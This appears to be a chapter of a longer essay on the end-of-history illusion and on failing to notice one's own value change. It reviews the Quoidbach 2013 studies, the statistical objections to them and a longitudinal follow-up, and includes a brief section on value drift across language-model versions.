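# The End-of-History Illusion and the Failure to Notice One's Own Value Change

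## What it means to miss a change in one's own values

The end-of-history illusion is the tendency to underestimate how much one will change in the future. The psychologists Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson named it in *The End of History Illusion* (2013). People also misremember their old convictions, and in some experiments they defend answers they never gave. Researchers have recently begun to ask similar questions of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose behaviour can change from one version to the next.

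To say that a person missed a change in their values, we need to know what a value is and how to tell that it has changed, and detecting the change is harder than it looks.

### Values and how psychologists score them

A value is something a person or system treats as important across many situations. Someone who values honesty, for example, cares about it at work, in a marriage and on a tax form. A view on this year's tax rates is an attitude, because it concerns one particular object. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory dominates this field, makes the same distinction and adds in *Basic Human Values* that people rank their values by importance. Few people ever stop caring about kindness, but the weight they give it changes when it competes with success or safety. Value change is therefore a difference in how important something is to the same person or system at two different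 times.

Schwartz derives ten basic values from what human beings must do to survive: look after their bodies, coordinate with other people, and keep their groups together. He holds that people in all cultures recognise these values.

| Value | What it aims at | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking, choosing and exploring for oneself | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
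| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Holding back from acts that upset others or break rules | Conservation |
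| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and beliefs | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The values form a circle, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible (a promotion can serve both achievement and power), while values on opposite sides conflict.

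Researchers can measure a person's values by asking about them. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate items such as "equality" or "pleasure" as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). The score for a value is the average rating across its items, which number three for hedonism and eight for universalism. Schwartz's other main instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, does not use the word "value". Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and mark how much each person is like them.

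Both methods rely on self-report, meaning what a person says, or a model writes, about their own values, dispositions or changes. Schwartz (2021) acknowledges in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that using the survey means assuming people have put their values into words for themselves and can report them accurately. The portraits require only that people can recognise their own values when they compare themselves with others.

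It is somewhat reassuring that people's ratings seem to reflect how they act and not only what they say, at least in the present. In one experiment that Schwartz describes, 90 students in Israel filled in the survey and then divided money between themselves and an unknown member of their group. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% made the cooperative choice, about twice the rate of any other group.

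### Predicted, recalled and actual change

Ines, a hypothetical person, rates four of the ten values in 2015, at age thirty, and again in 2025. In 2015 she also guesses her 2025 ratings, and in 2025 she tries to recall her 2015 ratings.

| | Achievement | Stimulation | Security | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in 2015 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Guess, made in 2015, of her 2025 rating | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
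| Rating in 2025 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Recollection, in 2025, of her 2015 rating | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Her predicted change is her guess minus her 2015 rating, which gives 0 for the first three values and +1 for benevolence. Her recalled change is her 2025 rating minus her recollection of 2015, which gives −2, 0, +1 and +1. Her actual change is her 2025 rating minus her 2015 rating, which gives −3, −1, +2 and +2. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) defines the three quantities this way, using one rating for each of Schwartz's ten values.

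One can average these numbers with or without their signs. Absolute change is the size of a change regardless of direction, while directional change keeps the plus or minus. Ines's values changed by an average of 2 points in absolute terms, but she recalls a change of 1 point and had predicted a quarter of a point. Her average directional change is zero because her losses in achievement and stimulation cancel her gains in security and benevolence. Reporting only the directional average would wrongly suggest that her values had stayed the same for ten years.

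The word "actual" promises a little too much, though. It still refers to a difference between two self-reports, and Ines may use the scale differently at forty. Suppose all her ratings had dropped by one point. Her priorities would be just what they were. The customary remedy, which Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, apply to their survey data, is to subtract each person's own average from all of that person's ratings, so that only relative importance is left. (After this step the changes across all the items have to sum to zero, so directional change means something only for one value at a time.)

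Noise is harder to remove. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite an average correlation of 0.75 between two rounds of value ratings only six weeks apart, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. Few people overhaul their values in six weeks. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020 and found an average correlation of 0.44 per value between the first and last rounds. But the correlation between the 2008 and 2009 rounds was already only 0.53. It is hard to believe that people's values changed that much in one year and then barely moved for eleven, so a good part of the shortfall probably comes from inconsistent answers. This noise affects measures of absolute change most, because random shifts up and down both count as change, whereas they tend to cancel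 in a directional average over many people.

Still, people's values do seem to change. Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of their values in 2008 and 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, and it was clearly lower for millennials, the youngest generation in the study (0.48), than for baby boomers (0.64). Smallenbroek and Stanciu used the same Dutch panel but kept people who had missed some rounds, giving them 10,860 adults between 25 and 70. They also found that individuals' values changed, more so among younger people. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found that values in Germany keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than before.

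Much value change happens without anyone deciding on it. Schwartz describes how people adapt their values to their circumstances, giving more weight to what they can attain and less to what they can't. Someone whose job leaves a lot of room for choice comes to value self-direction more and conformity less. The reverse holds for security and material comfort, which people value more when they lack them. Gradual, unintended value change is drift, and it is the kind one would expect people to overlook.

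### Four ways to miss it

Ines can fail to predict a change in her values. In 2015 she expected only benevolence to change, and only by one point. The end-of-history illusion is the broader claim that people tend to underestimate how much they will change, which one bad forecast can't prove.

She can also misremember her earlier values. In 2025 she believes she used to rate achievement at 5, but she had written 6. Similar errors on the other values make the change she recalls half as large as the actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues call looking back a "reconstructive process", meaning that people partly rebuild the past instead of retrieving it. If so, people can try honestly to remember and still be wrong.

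A third failure can happen within minutes. Suppose a researcher takes the sheet Ines has just filled in, secretly changes her 3 for achievement to a 6, and hands it back for discussion. She may talk about the 6 as her own, even though she gave her real answer only minutes ago. Psychologists call this choice blindness, the failure to report that someone has secretly swapped one's choice or answer. It suggests that people whose values have shifted may not notice the change even when shown an answer that no longer fits.

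Finally, Ines can look at both genuine sheets, see the 6 and the 3, and explain the difference away. She might say that in 2015 she took "achievement" to mean doing one's work well, which matters to her as much as ever. She could be right, since people do sometimes read the same word differently after ten years. But she could also be confabulating, that is, sincerely giving a false explanation, and a listener could not tell from her tone of voice.

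These failures are worth distinguishing because they don't have the same remedy. A diary would correct Ines's memory, but not a forecast she had already made. She would still have to notice that the old entries conflict with what she now thinks, and even if the record were perfect, she could explain the conflict away.

Ines could be exactly right about what matters to her in 2025 and still not know that any of it has changed. To notice a change, she has to compare her present values with her earlier ones, and looking inward shows her, at best, the present ones. For the earlier ones she needs a record or a memory. Feeling the same as ever is poor evidence that her values haven't changed, because a person whose values had drifted slowly enough could feel that way too.

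Ines could try to fill the gap with general knowledge. Schwartz reports survey data from 20 countries in which older people rate security higher (a correlation of 0.26 with age) and stimulation lower (−0.37), so she might reasonably guess that she has grown more cautious. Some of that pattern may reflect when people were born rather than ageing. Even if the generalisation is sound, she would make the same guess, wrongly, if she were an exception to it.

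### Language models and their versions

Developers make language models in two broad steps, which Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) describes for its Claude models. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people, until it can predict which word is likely to come next. In post-training, the developer makes the model useful, partly by rewarding answers that human reviewers prefer and partly by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples and can change how the model behaves. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, another round of training could change that character.

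Training can shift a model's values even when nobody intends it to. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned the same small pre-trained model on two popular datasets normally used to teach models to follow instructions, then asked the resulting models about immigration. Training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training on Alpaca, a machine-written set of tasks, raised it by only 0.01 and pushed the model towards supportive answers instead. With WildChat, most of the shift came in the first tenth of training. Bhatia and colleagues call any such shift during training "value drift", so their term also covers changes that are sudden or intended.

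A stance on immigration is closer to what Schwartz would call an attitude than to a value. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored 106 models on Schwartz's ten values, using survey questions and 150,000 queries per model. Successive releases in the same family had different profiles. The top three values were stimulation, universalism and achievement for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and stimulation, hedonism and universalism for GPT-5. It is unclear what it would mean for GPT-5 to value pleasure, and the scores describe answers to a questionnaire, which also vary when researchers repeat or reword the question. But Zhang and colleagues sensibly conclude that a model's version is "essential metadata" for any statement about its values.

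A developer who has kept the old version of a model can give the old and new versions the same questionnaire at the same time, which no psychologist can do with Ines at thirty and Ines at forty. The newer model doesn't have access to the old version by default. Anthropic notes that its models cannot consult their training data after training, and fine-tuning changes the weights that produced the earlier behaviour.

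Language models learn to describe themselves largely from text in which people describe themselves. Would a model also fail to notice its own changes, as people do? And if a fine-tuned model reported that it had changed, what would that report be based on?

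## Predicting one's future values: the 2013 end-of-history studies

Much of the debate about whether people foresee their own change goes back to *The End of History Illusion*, a three-page paper by Quoidbach and colleagues. They studied the personality, values and tastes of more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68 online, and concluded that people of all ages think they have changed a lot but expect to change relatively little from now on. They compared some people's forecasts with other people's memories instead of following anyone for ten years, and most of the criticism is about what such a comparison can show.

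### Reporters and predictors

Quoidbach and colleagues recruited nearly all the participants through a link on the website of *Leurs Secrets du Bonheur* ("Their Secrets of Happiness"), a television show that ran on the French channel France 2 from October 2011 to January 2012. The show invited viewers to take part in research on the website. The researchers did not pay participants but promised them feedback on their wellbeing.

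In the personality study, 7,519 people described themselves on a ten-item questionnaire covering five broad traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The researchers then randomly assigned them to two groups. "Reporters" filled in the questionnaire again as they would have ten years earlier, and "predictors" filled it in as they expected to ten years later. For each person, the researchers averaged the absolute changes across the five traits, which gave recalled change for reporters and predicted change for predictors.

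The researchers compared the predictions of people aged *a* with the reports of people aged *a* + 10, so that both groups were describing the same ten years of life. Eighteen-year-olds looking ahead to 28 were matched with 28-year-olds looking back to 18, and so on up to predictors of 58 and reporters of 68, which makes 41 pairs of ages. Comparing predictions and memories from people of the same age would have been unfair, because personalities settle as people get older, and a 30-year-old may be right to expect less change in the next decade than in the last.

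Ines, the hypothetical woman who rated her values at thirty and at forty, would have taken part in such a study only once. The study would have compared the average change she predicted at thirty, a quarter of a point, with the change that forty-year-old strangers remembered. If they recalled an average change of 1 point, as Ines later did, the gap of three quarters of a point would have counted towards the illusion.

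At every age, predictors expected less change than reporters ten years older remembered. The table gives the size of this gap as a regression coefficient, adjusted for age. A negative coefficient means that predicted change was smaller than remembered change.

| What people described | Participants | Gap, all ages | Gap, aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | −0.14 | No sign that the gap varied with age |
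| Values | 2,717 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| Preferences | 7,130 | −0.19 | −0.08 |

These coefficients don't translate directly into points on a rating scale. They show that there was a gap and give some idea of its strength, but they can't show whether people expect, say, half as much change as they should.

One possible explanation is that predictors and reporters understood the questions differently, so that "agreeable" meant one thing to people thinking about the future and another to people thinking about the past. To check, the researchers had another 613 people aged 28 to 58 do both tasks, so that any personal interpretation of a word would affect a person's prediction and memory alike. They still found a gap between predicted and reported change.

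### Values, and why the gap narrows with age

The values study had the same design. A new group of 2,717 people rated the importance of ten basic values from Schwartz's survey, including hedonism and security. They then rated the values again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. As before, people looking back reported more change than people looking ahead predicted, and the coefficient was the largest in the table.

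Older people both remembered and expected less change in their values than younger people did. The gap between remembered and expected change also narrowed with age, though it was still clear among people aged 50 and over. This narrowing could mean that people slowly learn how changeable they are. It could equally mean that their values change less in later life, as the Dutch panel data suggest, so that someone who always expects to stay about the same is less wrong at sixty than at twenty without having learned anything.

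The score adds up changes in the separate ratings, so it also counts a general rise or fall that leaves a person's priorities unchanged. A reporter may well remember caring less about everything at twenty, but a predictor would need an unusual view of her future to expect that she will soon care more about everything. This difference may explain some of the gap, but it's hard to know how much because the paper gives no results for relative importance.

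### Friends, food and a concert ticket

Memories of how much one used to care about security are hard to trust, so for their third study Quoidbach and colleagues chose things they thought people would remember well. They asked 7,130 people to name their favourite type of music, food and holiday, their favourite hobby and their best friend. Reporters said whether each had been the same ten years before, and predictors said whether each would be the same in ten years. Reporters answered "different" more often than predictors did.

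This argument is fairly persuasive. Suppose people remember having had a different best friend ten years ago but expect to keep their current one. The mistake is unlikely to be in the memory, because people would then have to keep the same best friend for decades while falsely remembering that they had changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers cited no data on how well people remember such preferences. That is true, but people seem likely to remember a best friend's name more reliably than how they would have rated hedonism ten years ago.

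In the last study, the researchers recruited 170 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some named their current favourite band and said how much they would pay today to see it perform in ten years. Others named their favourite band of ten years earlier and said how much they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group would pay $129 on average, 61% more than the second group's $80. The researchers concluded that people "substantially overpaid" for a chance to indulge a present taste later.

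The payments were hypothetical. Jarrett also doubted that the comparison was fair, because people know things about an old favourite band that they can't know about a current one. They may have disliked its later albums, or seen it live so often that another concert isn't worth much to them. Fans of a current band can still hope that its best work is to come. These are good reasons to distrust the 61% as a measure of misjudged taste, although a good forecaster would have allowed for the possibility of disliking a band's later albums.

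### Whether the error lies in memory or in forecasting

A gap between remembered and predicted change could arise because people predicting their future expect too little change or because people recalling their past exaggerate how much they have changed. To find out which, Quoidbach and colleagues used existing data from the Midlife in the United States (MIDUS) survey, which gave 3,808 adults a personality questionnaire in 1995–96 and again in 2004–06.

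MIDUS used a different questionnaire with a different scale, so the researchers could not compare point changes directly and compared intraclass correlations instead. The kind they used is 1 when everyone's second score equals their first and falls as the scores move apart, so a lower figure means more change. It also falls when everyone's score shifts by the same amount. If all 3,808 people had become one point more agreeable, an ordinary correlation would still be 1, but the intraclass correlation would be lower.

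| Scores compared | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Actual change: MIDUS participants in 1995–96 and in 2004–06 | 0.52 |
| Recalled change: reporters' present and remembered personality | 0.51 |
| Predicted change: predictors' present and expected personality | 0.65 |

Recalled change was almost exactly as large as actual change, but predicted change was clearly smaller. This suggests that people recall fairly well how much they have changed, and that the error is mainly in their predictions.

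The check is clever, but it is limited evidence. The French viewers and the Americans in MIDUS answered different questions, so the near-perfect match between 0.51 and 0.52 may be partly luck. Inconsistent answering also lowers the MIDUS figure, which makes actual change look larger than it was. Finally, the match concerns only the amount of change. Reporters could remember that correctly and still be wrong about which traits had changed, or in which direction.

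The MIDUS personality scores provided no such check for values, so the claim that people underestimate change in their values rests only on forecasts and memories. Accepting that claim requires assuming that people remember their old values about as well as their old personalities.

### The best-guess objection

Shane Frederick, who studies decision-making at Yale, raised a different problem on the day the paper came out, one that would remain even if everyone's memory were perfect. He told Miller (2013), in *Your Elusive Future Self*, that people may expect to change a great deal without knowing in what way, and so may predict the status quo. He had found the same pattern of forecasts and memories in a much smaller study for his doctoral thesis, published in 2003, and thought it might show a sensible reluctance to predict the unknowable.

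Within days, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg developed this thought into a precise criticism on his blog. He argued that the researchers had asked people for one quantity and treated the answer as another, which he called "a somewhat subtle mistake, but a bad mistake". The statistics blog post *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) quoted these words and agreed with him.

Suppose Ines rates achievement at 5. She expects that in ten years she will rate it at 7 if her career takes off, or at 3 if she has children and loses interest in promotion, and she thinks the two equally likely. When asked to predict her rating in ten years, she gives the average, 5. The researchers subtract her current 5 and record a predicted change of 0, even though she is certain her rating will change by 2 points.

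Ten years later, a hundred people like her might be split evenly, with fifty at 3 and fifty at 7. They all correctly remember being at 5, so they all report a change of 2. Although none of them has made a mistake, their average predicted change was 0 and their average recalled change is 2, which is the pattern that Quoidbach and colleagues call an illusion.

In general, let *c* be a person's current rating, *X* the future rating, which the person doesn't yet know, and E the average over everything that might happen. If a person gives the average as a best guess, the predicted change in these studies is |E(*X*) − *c*|. The reporters, if they remember correctly, supply an estimate of E|*X* − *c*|. Possible rises and falls cancel in a prediction before anyone takes the absolute value, but they can't cancel in the reports, because each reporter's rating has moved only one way. So the reporters'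 figure can never be smaller, and it is larger whenever people think their ratings might either rise or fall.

How much larger depends on how well people know whether their ratings will rise or fall. In each row below, a person whose current rating is 5 thinks two future ratings are equally likely.

| Possible future ratings | Best guess | Predicted change | Expected absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
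| 3 or 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 or 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

All three people expect to move by 2 points on average, but only the one who is sure of going down gets a score that reflects this. The objection therefore applies only when people are unsure which way they will move, and it is strongest when they can't tell at all.

Someone who is sure she will end at 3 or 7 might not answer 5, because 5 is bound to be wrong. *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, which covers 16 studies of how laypeople make and judge single-number forecasts, concludes that they often care more about being exactly right than about keeping their average error small. A person like that would say 3 or 7. But the objection doesn't depend on such an extreme example. Suppose Ines gives herself a 30% chance of staying at 5, a 20% chance each of 4 and 6, and a 15% chance each of 3 and 7. Then 5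 is both the average and the most likely rating, so she should say 5 whichever she cares about more. Her expected absolute change is still 1 point.

The study of preferences has a similar weakness, even though predictors only had to say whether their favourite food, for example, would be different, not what it would be. Suppose each of the five preferences has a 40% chance of changing within ten years. "The same" is then the better answer for each one, since it will be right 60% of the time, so a careful predictor gives that answer five times and scores 0. On average, though, two of the five will change, and the chance that at least one will is about 92%. Big Think reported Ellenberg's own version of this argument in a postscript added on 8 January 2013 to its article about the paper. In his version, a person expects to change a lot but answers "no" to every specific question, and shows no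 bias.

This objection works only when the chance of change is below one half. If each of the five preferences had a 60% chance of changing, a careful predictor would answer "different" for all five, but only three would change on average, so people would appear to overestimate change. The objection can therefore explain the result for preferences if most of them are more likely than not to last ten years, which is easy to believe of a best friend or a favourite kind of food.

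The MIDUS comparison doesn't answer this objection, because it tested people's memory, and the objection holds even if their memory is accurate. If all the predictors had been like the version of Ines who might end at 3 or 7, they would have repeated their current scores, and their intraclass correlation would have been 1 however much change they expected. The predictors' correlation of 0.65, compared with an actual 0.52, is consistent with people underestimating change, but also with their making reasonable best guesses with some idea of the direction.

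The concert study holds up rather better. A current favourite band can't rise any higher in a person's ranking, so if she expects her tastes to change, she can expect to like the band less. Uncertainty about the direction of change shouldn't make her answer $129. Something similar holds for anyone who already gives a value the top rating. But the concert study is also the smallest and has the most rival explanations.

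Ellenberg's objection is mathematically correct, and it applies to the main results for personality, values and preferences. It shows that unbiased people could have given these answers, but the illusion may still be real, because biased people could have given them too. Someone who has never considered that she might change would also write 5. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* says that commenters on Ellenberg's blog went back to the raw data and found that the effect largely disappeared under a correct analysis, though only some of the data sets allowed one. The post gives no figures, so this is little more than a reason for caution.

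### Asking people directly how much they will change

Quoidbach and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They recognized that predictors might know they would change but hesitate to predict anything specific because they didn't know how. To test this, they asked another 1,163 visitors to the same website how much they had changed "as a person" in the past decade and how much they expected to change in the next. Again, predictors expected less change than reporters ten years older remembered, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.007).

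This is the best reply in the paper. If Ines will end at either 3 or 7, she has no reason to answer this question with "not much", because it is about the amount of change, regardless of direction. According to the postscript at Big Think, this was also the only one of the studies in which people compared like with like.

Jarrett thought that it still didn't entirely deal with the problem, and it might not. People could quite naturally estimate how much they will change by picturing themselves in ten years and seeing how different that self looks. But they will probably picture their likeliest future self, which for many people resembles the present one. The researchers would then have asked for an expected amount of change and received, as before, the difference between the present self and a best guess at the future one. People could avoid this by picturing several different futures and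 averaging the differences, but that seems like a lot of work for an online survey.

Nobody measured how much these 1,163 people went on to change, and the MIDUS figures can't fill that gap because they come from trait questionnaires, not from a general question about changing "as a person". People may also overstate how much they have changed when the question is this vague. A decade that included a divorce and a move abroad may feel transformative even to someone who cares about the same things as before. The question also doesn't mention values, so a respondent could have been thinking about her confidence, her health or her taste in clothes.

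Still, the follow-up makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to arithmetic. People do seem to expect less change in general than slightly older people report. But the follow-up doesn't show how much of the large gap for values would remain if people could say "I expect to move by 2 points, but I don't know which way". The researchers didn't ask about values in that way, and Jarrett noted at the time that the values study addressed neither this problem nor the problem of memory.

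The distinction also matters outside the laboratory. Gilbert told Miller that any lifetime commitment rests on a belief that you know who you will be in ten years. Two people can both answer 5 on the questionnaire for different reasons. One who knows she may end at 3 or 7 can plan for both, by keeping her savings flexible or putting off a tattoo, while one who can't imagine anything other than 5 will not.

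### Two proposed causes

Quoidbach and colleagues offer two explanations but say their data can't settle the cause. One concerns motives: most people think well of their own personality, values and tastes, and like to believe that they know themselves. The prospect of change threatens both beliefs, since it implies that their present values could be improved on or that they don't know themselves so well. Gilbert told Dotinga (2013) more bluntly, in *People underestimate how much they might change in the future*, that most people think they have the right values and that it is comforting to believe change has basically stopped.

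The other explanation is that imagining a future self is usually harder than remembering a former one, because it means constructing something new rather than reconstructing something that existed. People often judge how likely a thing is by how easily it comes to mind, so if they struggle to imagine caring less about achievement, they may conclude that it won't happen. Imagining a new best friend is an extreme case, since one's best friend in ten years may be someone one has never met.

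The researchers tested neither idea, and Jarrett called the speculation premature. He also objected that many people doubt themselves and hardly regard their own character as a finished success. Both ideas could be tested. If people underestimate change because they admire themselves, those who dislike themselves should expect more change, or at least hope for it. If people underestimate change because it is hard to imagine, they should predict more of it after someone helps them picture a different future in detail.

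Forecasts about other people would also be informative. Leaf Van Boven, a social psychologist at the University of Colorado, told Miller that people fully expect others to change and make an exception only for themselves. Jarrett, writing eleven days later, treated this as an open question. If Van Boven is right, that counts against the best-guess objection. People usually know even less about which way a neighbour will change than about which way they will, so if they were only making best guesses, they should predict at least as little change for the neighbour. His claim would also fit the explanation from motives rather well, since few people have much reason to want to believe that their neighbour has finished changing.

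Gilbert's advice was to stop imagining the future and look at people who are already living in it. He and his colleagues had found earlier that people predict their reactions to an event more accurately when they know how others reacted to it. The advice has another advantage for predicting values, which he didn't mention. A group of forty-year-olds could tell Ines which way people's values tend to move and also how much their values end up differing, which a single best guess leaves out.

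### Who took part, and which decade they described

Four fifths of the people in the personality study were women, and everyone in it had come to the website of a programme about happiness. Susan Krauss Whitbourne, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts, told Dotinga that it was unclear how well they represented the general population. Gilbert answered that no study can represent the population accurately, which is true but does little to defend this sample. People who seek out a programme about the secrets of happiness, and want feedback on their wellbeing, may be unusually inclined to see their past as a story of personal growth, and so to report a lot of past change. The figures for recalled and actual change in personality were similar, which is some reassurance, but again there are no comparable figures for values.

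Whitbourne also thought the ten-year interval arbitrary. Any interval would be, but the bigger problem is that the studies don't show whether people misjudge how much they will change over the next two years or the next thirty.

The comparison between ages is a more serious problem. The researchers randomly assigned people to look forward or back, so predictors and reporters of the same age should be alike. But they compared 30-year-old predictors with 40-year-old reporters, and random assignment doesn't make those groups alike. They were born ten years apart, and the 40-year-olds who visit such a website may differ from the 30-year-olds who do. The two groups were also describing different decades, since around the end of 2011 predictors were thinking about the years up to 2021 and reporters about the years since 2001. If the earlier decade changed people more than the later one would, the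 predictors could have been right about themselves and still have appeared to underestimate how much they would change.

The only way to know is to ask people for a forecast and then wait to see how accurate it was. In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson list their own 2013 paper among the studies limited by a reliance on memories or on reports from peers. Waiting would remove the need to rely on memories or to compare people with strangers of another age. But it would not answer the best-guess objection. If Ines writes 5 because she expects to end at 3 or 7, her forecast will be 2 points off however carefully someone measures her ten years later.

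## Following the same people over time

Molouki and colleagues asked people to predict their own future answers to a set of questions, then later asked them the same questions again. The first group was 155 American college students, averaging about 22 years old, who took part in December 2013 and December 2014. The second was 203 students about to graduate, who took part in May 2016 and again that September. The graduates all left college during those four months, and the researchers thought this might be enough to change them even in such a short time.

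Everyone rated five personality traits on a slider from 0 to 100 and Schwartz's ten values on a nine-point scale. The graduates also completed a ten-item personality questionnaire used in the 2013 studies and a quiz of ten factual questions, such as how many of the world's tallest buildings are in the United States. Like Ines, participants rated themselves in both rounds, adding a prediction in the first and a recollection in the second. The researchers could therefore compare each person with themselves instead of with someone ten years older.

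### Too little change, too much improvement

The table gives the average differences across all six measures, two from the students and four from the graduates. The unit is *d*, the size of a difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. In the last column, a plus sign means more improvement in the first quantity than in the second.

| Comparison | Absolute change | Directional change |
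|---|---|---|
| Predicted against actual | −0.72 | +0.22 |
| Recalled against actual | −0.51 | −0.03 (no clear difference) |
| Predicted against recalled | −0.18 | +0.30 |

As in the 2013 paper, people predicted less absolute change than they recalled, but the difference was small. Both the predicted and recalled amounts were much smaller than the change the researchers measured. This counts against the 2013 paper's conclusion, based on personality data, that people remember the amount of change fairly well and go wrong mainly in their forecasts.

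To decide whether a change was an improvement, Molouki and colleagues asked a separate group of 100 people how they would feel if each trait or value rose or fell. On average, they welcomed a rise and disliked a fall in all five traits and nine of the ten values (they were indifferent about conformity). The researchers therefore counted rises as improvements and falls as declines.

Of the 155 students, 78 ended the year with lower personality scores on average than they started with. Their scores fell by 12.25 points, but they had predicted a gain of 3.62, so their forecasts were 15.87 points too high. The other 77 predicted a gain of 7.73 points and gained 13.07, so their forecasts were only 5.34 points too low. Molouki and colleagues conclude that people's main mistake is to neglect the possibility of getting worse, rather than to expect to stay the same.

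I would put less weight on the difference between 15.87 and 5.34 than they do.

Suppose all 155 students had forecast a gain of 5.7 points, the group's average forecast. Those who declined would have been wrong by 17.9 points and those who improved by 7.4. The difference between these errors, 10.5 points, is the same as in the real data, so the real difference mostly reflects the fact that the students as a group expected to improve and didn't. Their average actual change was about a third of a point. The forecasts of decline are more informative. Fewer students predicted a decline than went through one, and those who predicted one expected it to be smaller than the typical decline.

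The students were still too optimistic, and the best-guess objection doesn't explain why. Someone who may go up or down can sensibly predict no change, but if everyone in a group makes their best guess, the average guess should be close to the average outcome. These students predicted an average change of +5.7, and the actual average was +0.3.

Ines made both mistakes. She predicted too little change, and she expected one of her four ratings to rise and none to fall, but two fell.

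### The results for values

Both groups also predicted and recalled less absolute change in their values than their ratings showed. People whose ratings fell overall again made larger forecasting errors than people whose ratings rose (*d* = 0.73 among the students and 0.43 among the graduates). The difference was probably between 0.3 and 0.8 points on the nine-point scale for the students and between 0.1 and 0.5 for the graduates.

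Memory was less consistent between the two groups. The students recalled more improvement in their values than their ratings showed, while the graduates recalled the same amount or less. One group was followed for a year and the other for four months, and only the graduates were all going through the same upheaval, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

It is also unclear what it means for someone's values to "improve" overall. A person whose average rating rises says she cares more about power, tradition, pleasure and nearly everything else, but her priorities may be the same. If the researchers had subtracted each person's average from her ratings, as is customary in research on values, there would have been no overall improvement to predict. Molouki and colleagues did ask the graduates whether they saw each change as an improvement or a decline, and the overall pattern held.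 This accounts for people's different views of what counts as an improvement, but it doesn't show whether their priorities changed or they just cared more about everything.

### How random error can look like change

Suppose that achievement matters exactly as much to Ines at forty as it did at thirty, but that each of her ratings contains a random error, for example from her mood or tiredness that day, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between her two ratings then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. If that difference follows a bell curve centred on zero, its average size is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Her two ratings will therefore differ by 2/√π, or about 1.13 points, on average, even though her values haven't changed.

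This error doesn't affect her forecast in the same way, because she makes it a few minutes after rating herself. If she has just written 6 and expects to stay the same, she writes 6 again. Her predicted change is 0 and her measured change averages 1.13, so she seems to have underestimated a change that never happened. Her memory would seem to fail too, because at forty she would rate herself and then "recall" the same number.

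The error matters most when there is little real change. With the same error of 1 point in each rating:

| Real change | Average absolute change measured | Average directional change measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 0 |
| +1 | 1.40 | +1 |
| +2 | 2.10 | +2 |
| +3 | 3.02 | +3 |

This could explain much of the two largest differences that Molouki and colleagues found, since both compare answers from a single sitting with answers given months apart. It can't so easily explain why people predicted less change than they recalled, because predictions and recollections both came from a single sitting. It also can't explain the excess of predicted improvement, since random errors cancel out in an average that counts the direction of each change.

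Molouki and colleagues included the quiz because it measured performance objectively, but an objective score can also vary by luck. The graduates answered different questions of similar difficulty in each round. A person with an even chance of getting each question right would score about 1.8 questions differently, on average, between two such quizzes, even if she learned and forgot nothing.

Participants underestimated absolute change on every measure except the ten-item personality questionnaire, which was also the more reliable of the two personality scales. When the researchers gave both scales to another 215 people twice, two weeks apart, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.923 on the ten-item scale and 0.795 on the five-item scale. If personalities stayed the same over those two weeks, random error alone would produce an average absolute change of about 0.3 standard deviations on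 the ten-item scale and 0.5 on the five-item scale.

The same graduates filled in both scales over the same four months, so the exception can't be due to different people or a different interval. It would be expected if much of the apparent underestimation came from noise. But the scales also described the traits in different words, and one had seven points while the other was a hundred-point slider. People may also have been better at predicting their answers to the questions on the longer scale. One exception over four months is a good reason to doubt the size of the illusion, but it doesn't show that people forecast their values accurately over ten years.

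### The dispute over life satisfaction

The MIDUS survey asked American adults to forecast over a much longer period. They rated their lives from 0 (worst possible) to 10 (best possible) at present, ten years earlier and, as they expected, ten years ahead. The survey went back to the same people about every nine years, so researchers could compare the forecasts with later ratings. These ratings measure life satisfaction, which isn't a value, and a divorce can lower it without changing what a person cares about.

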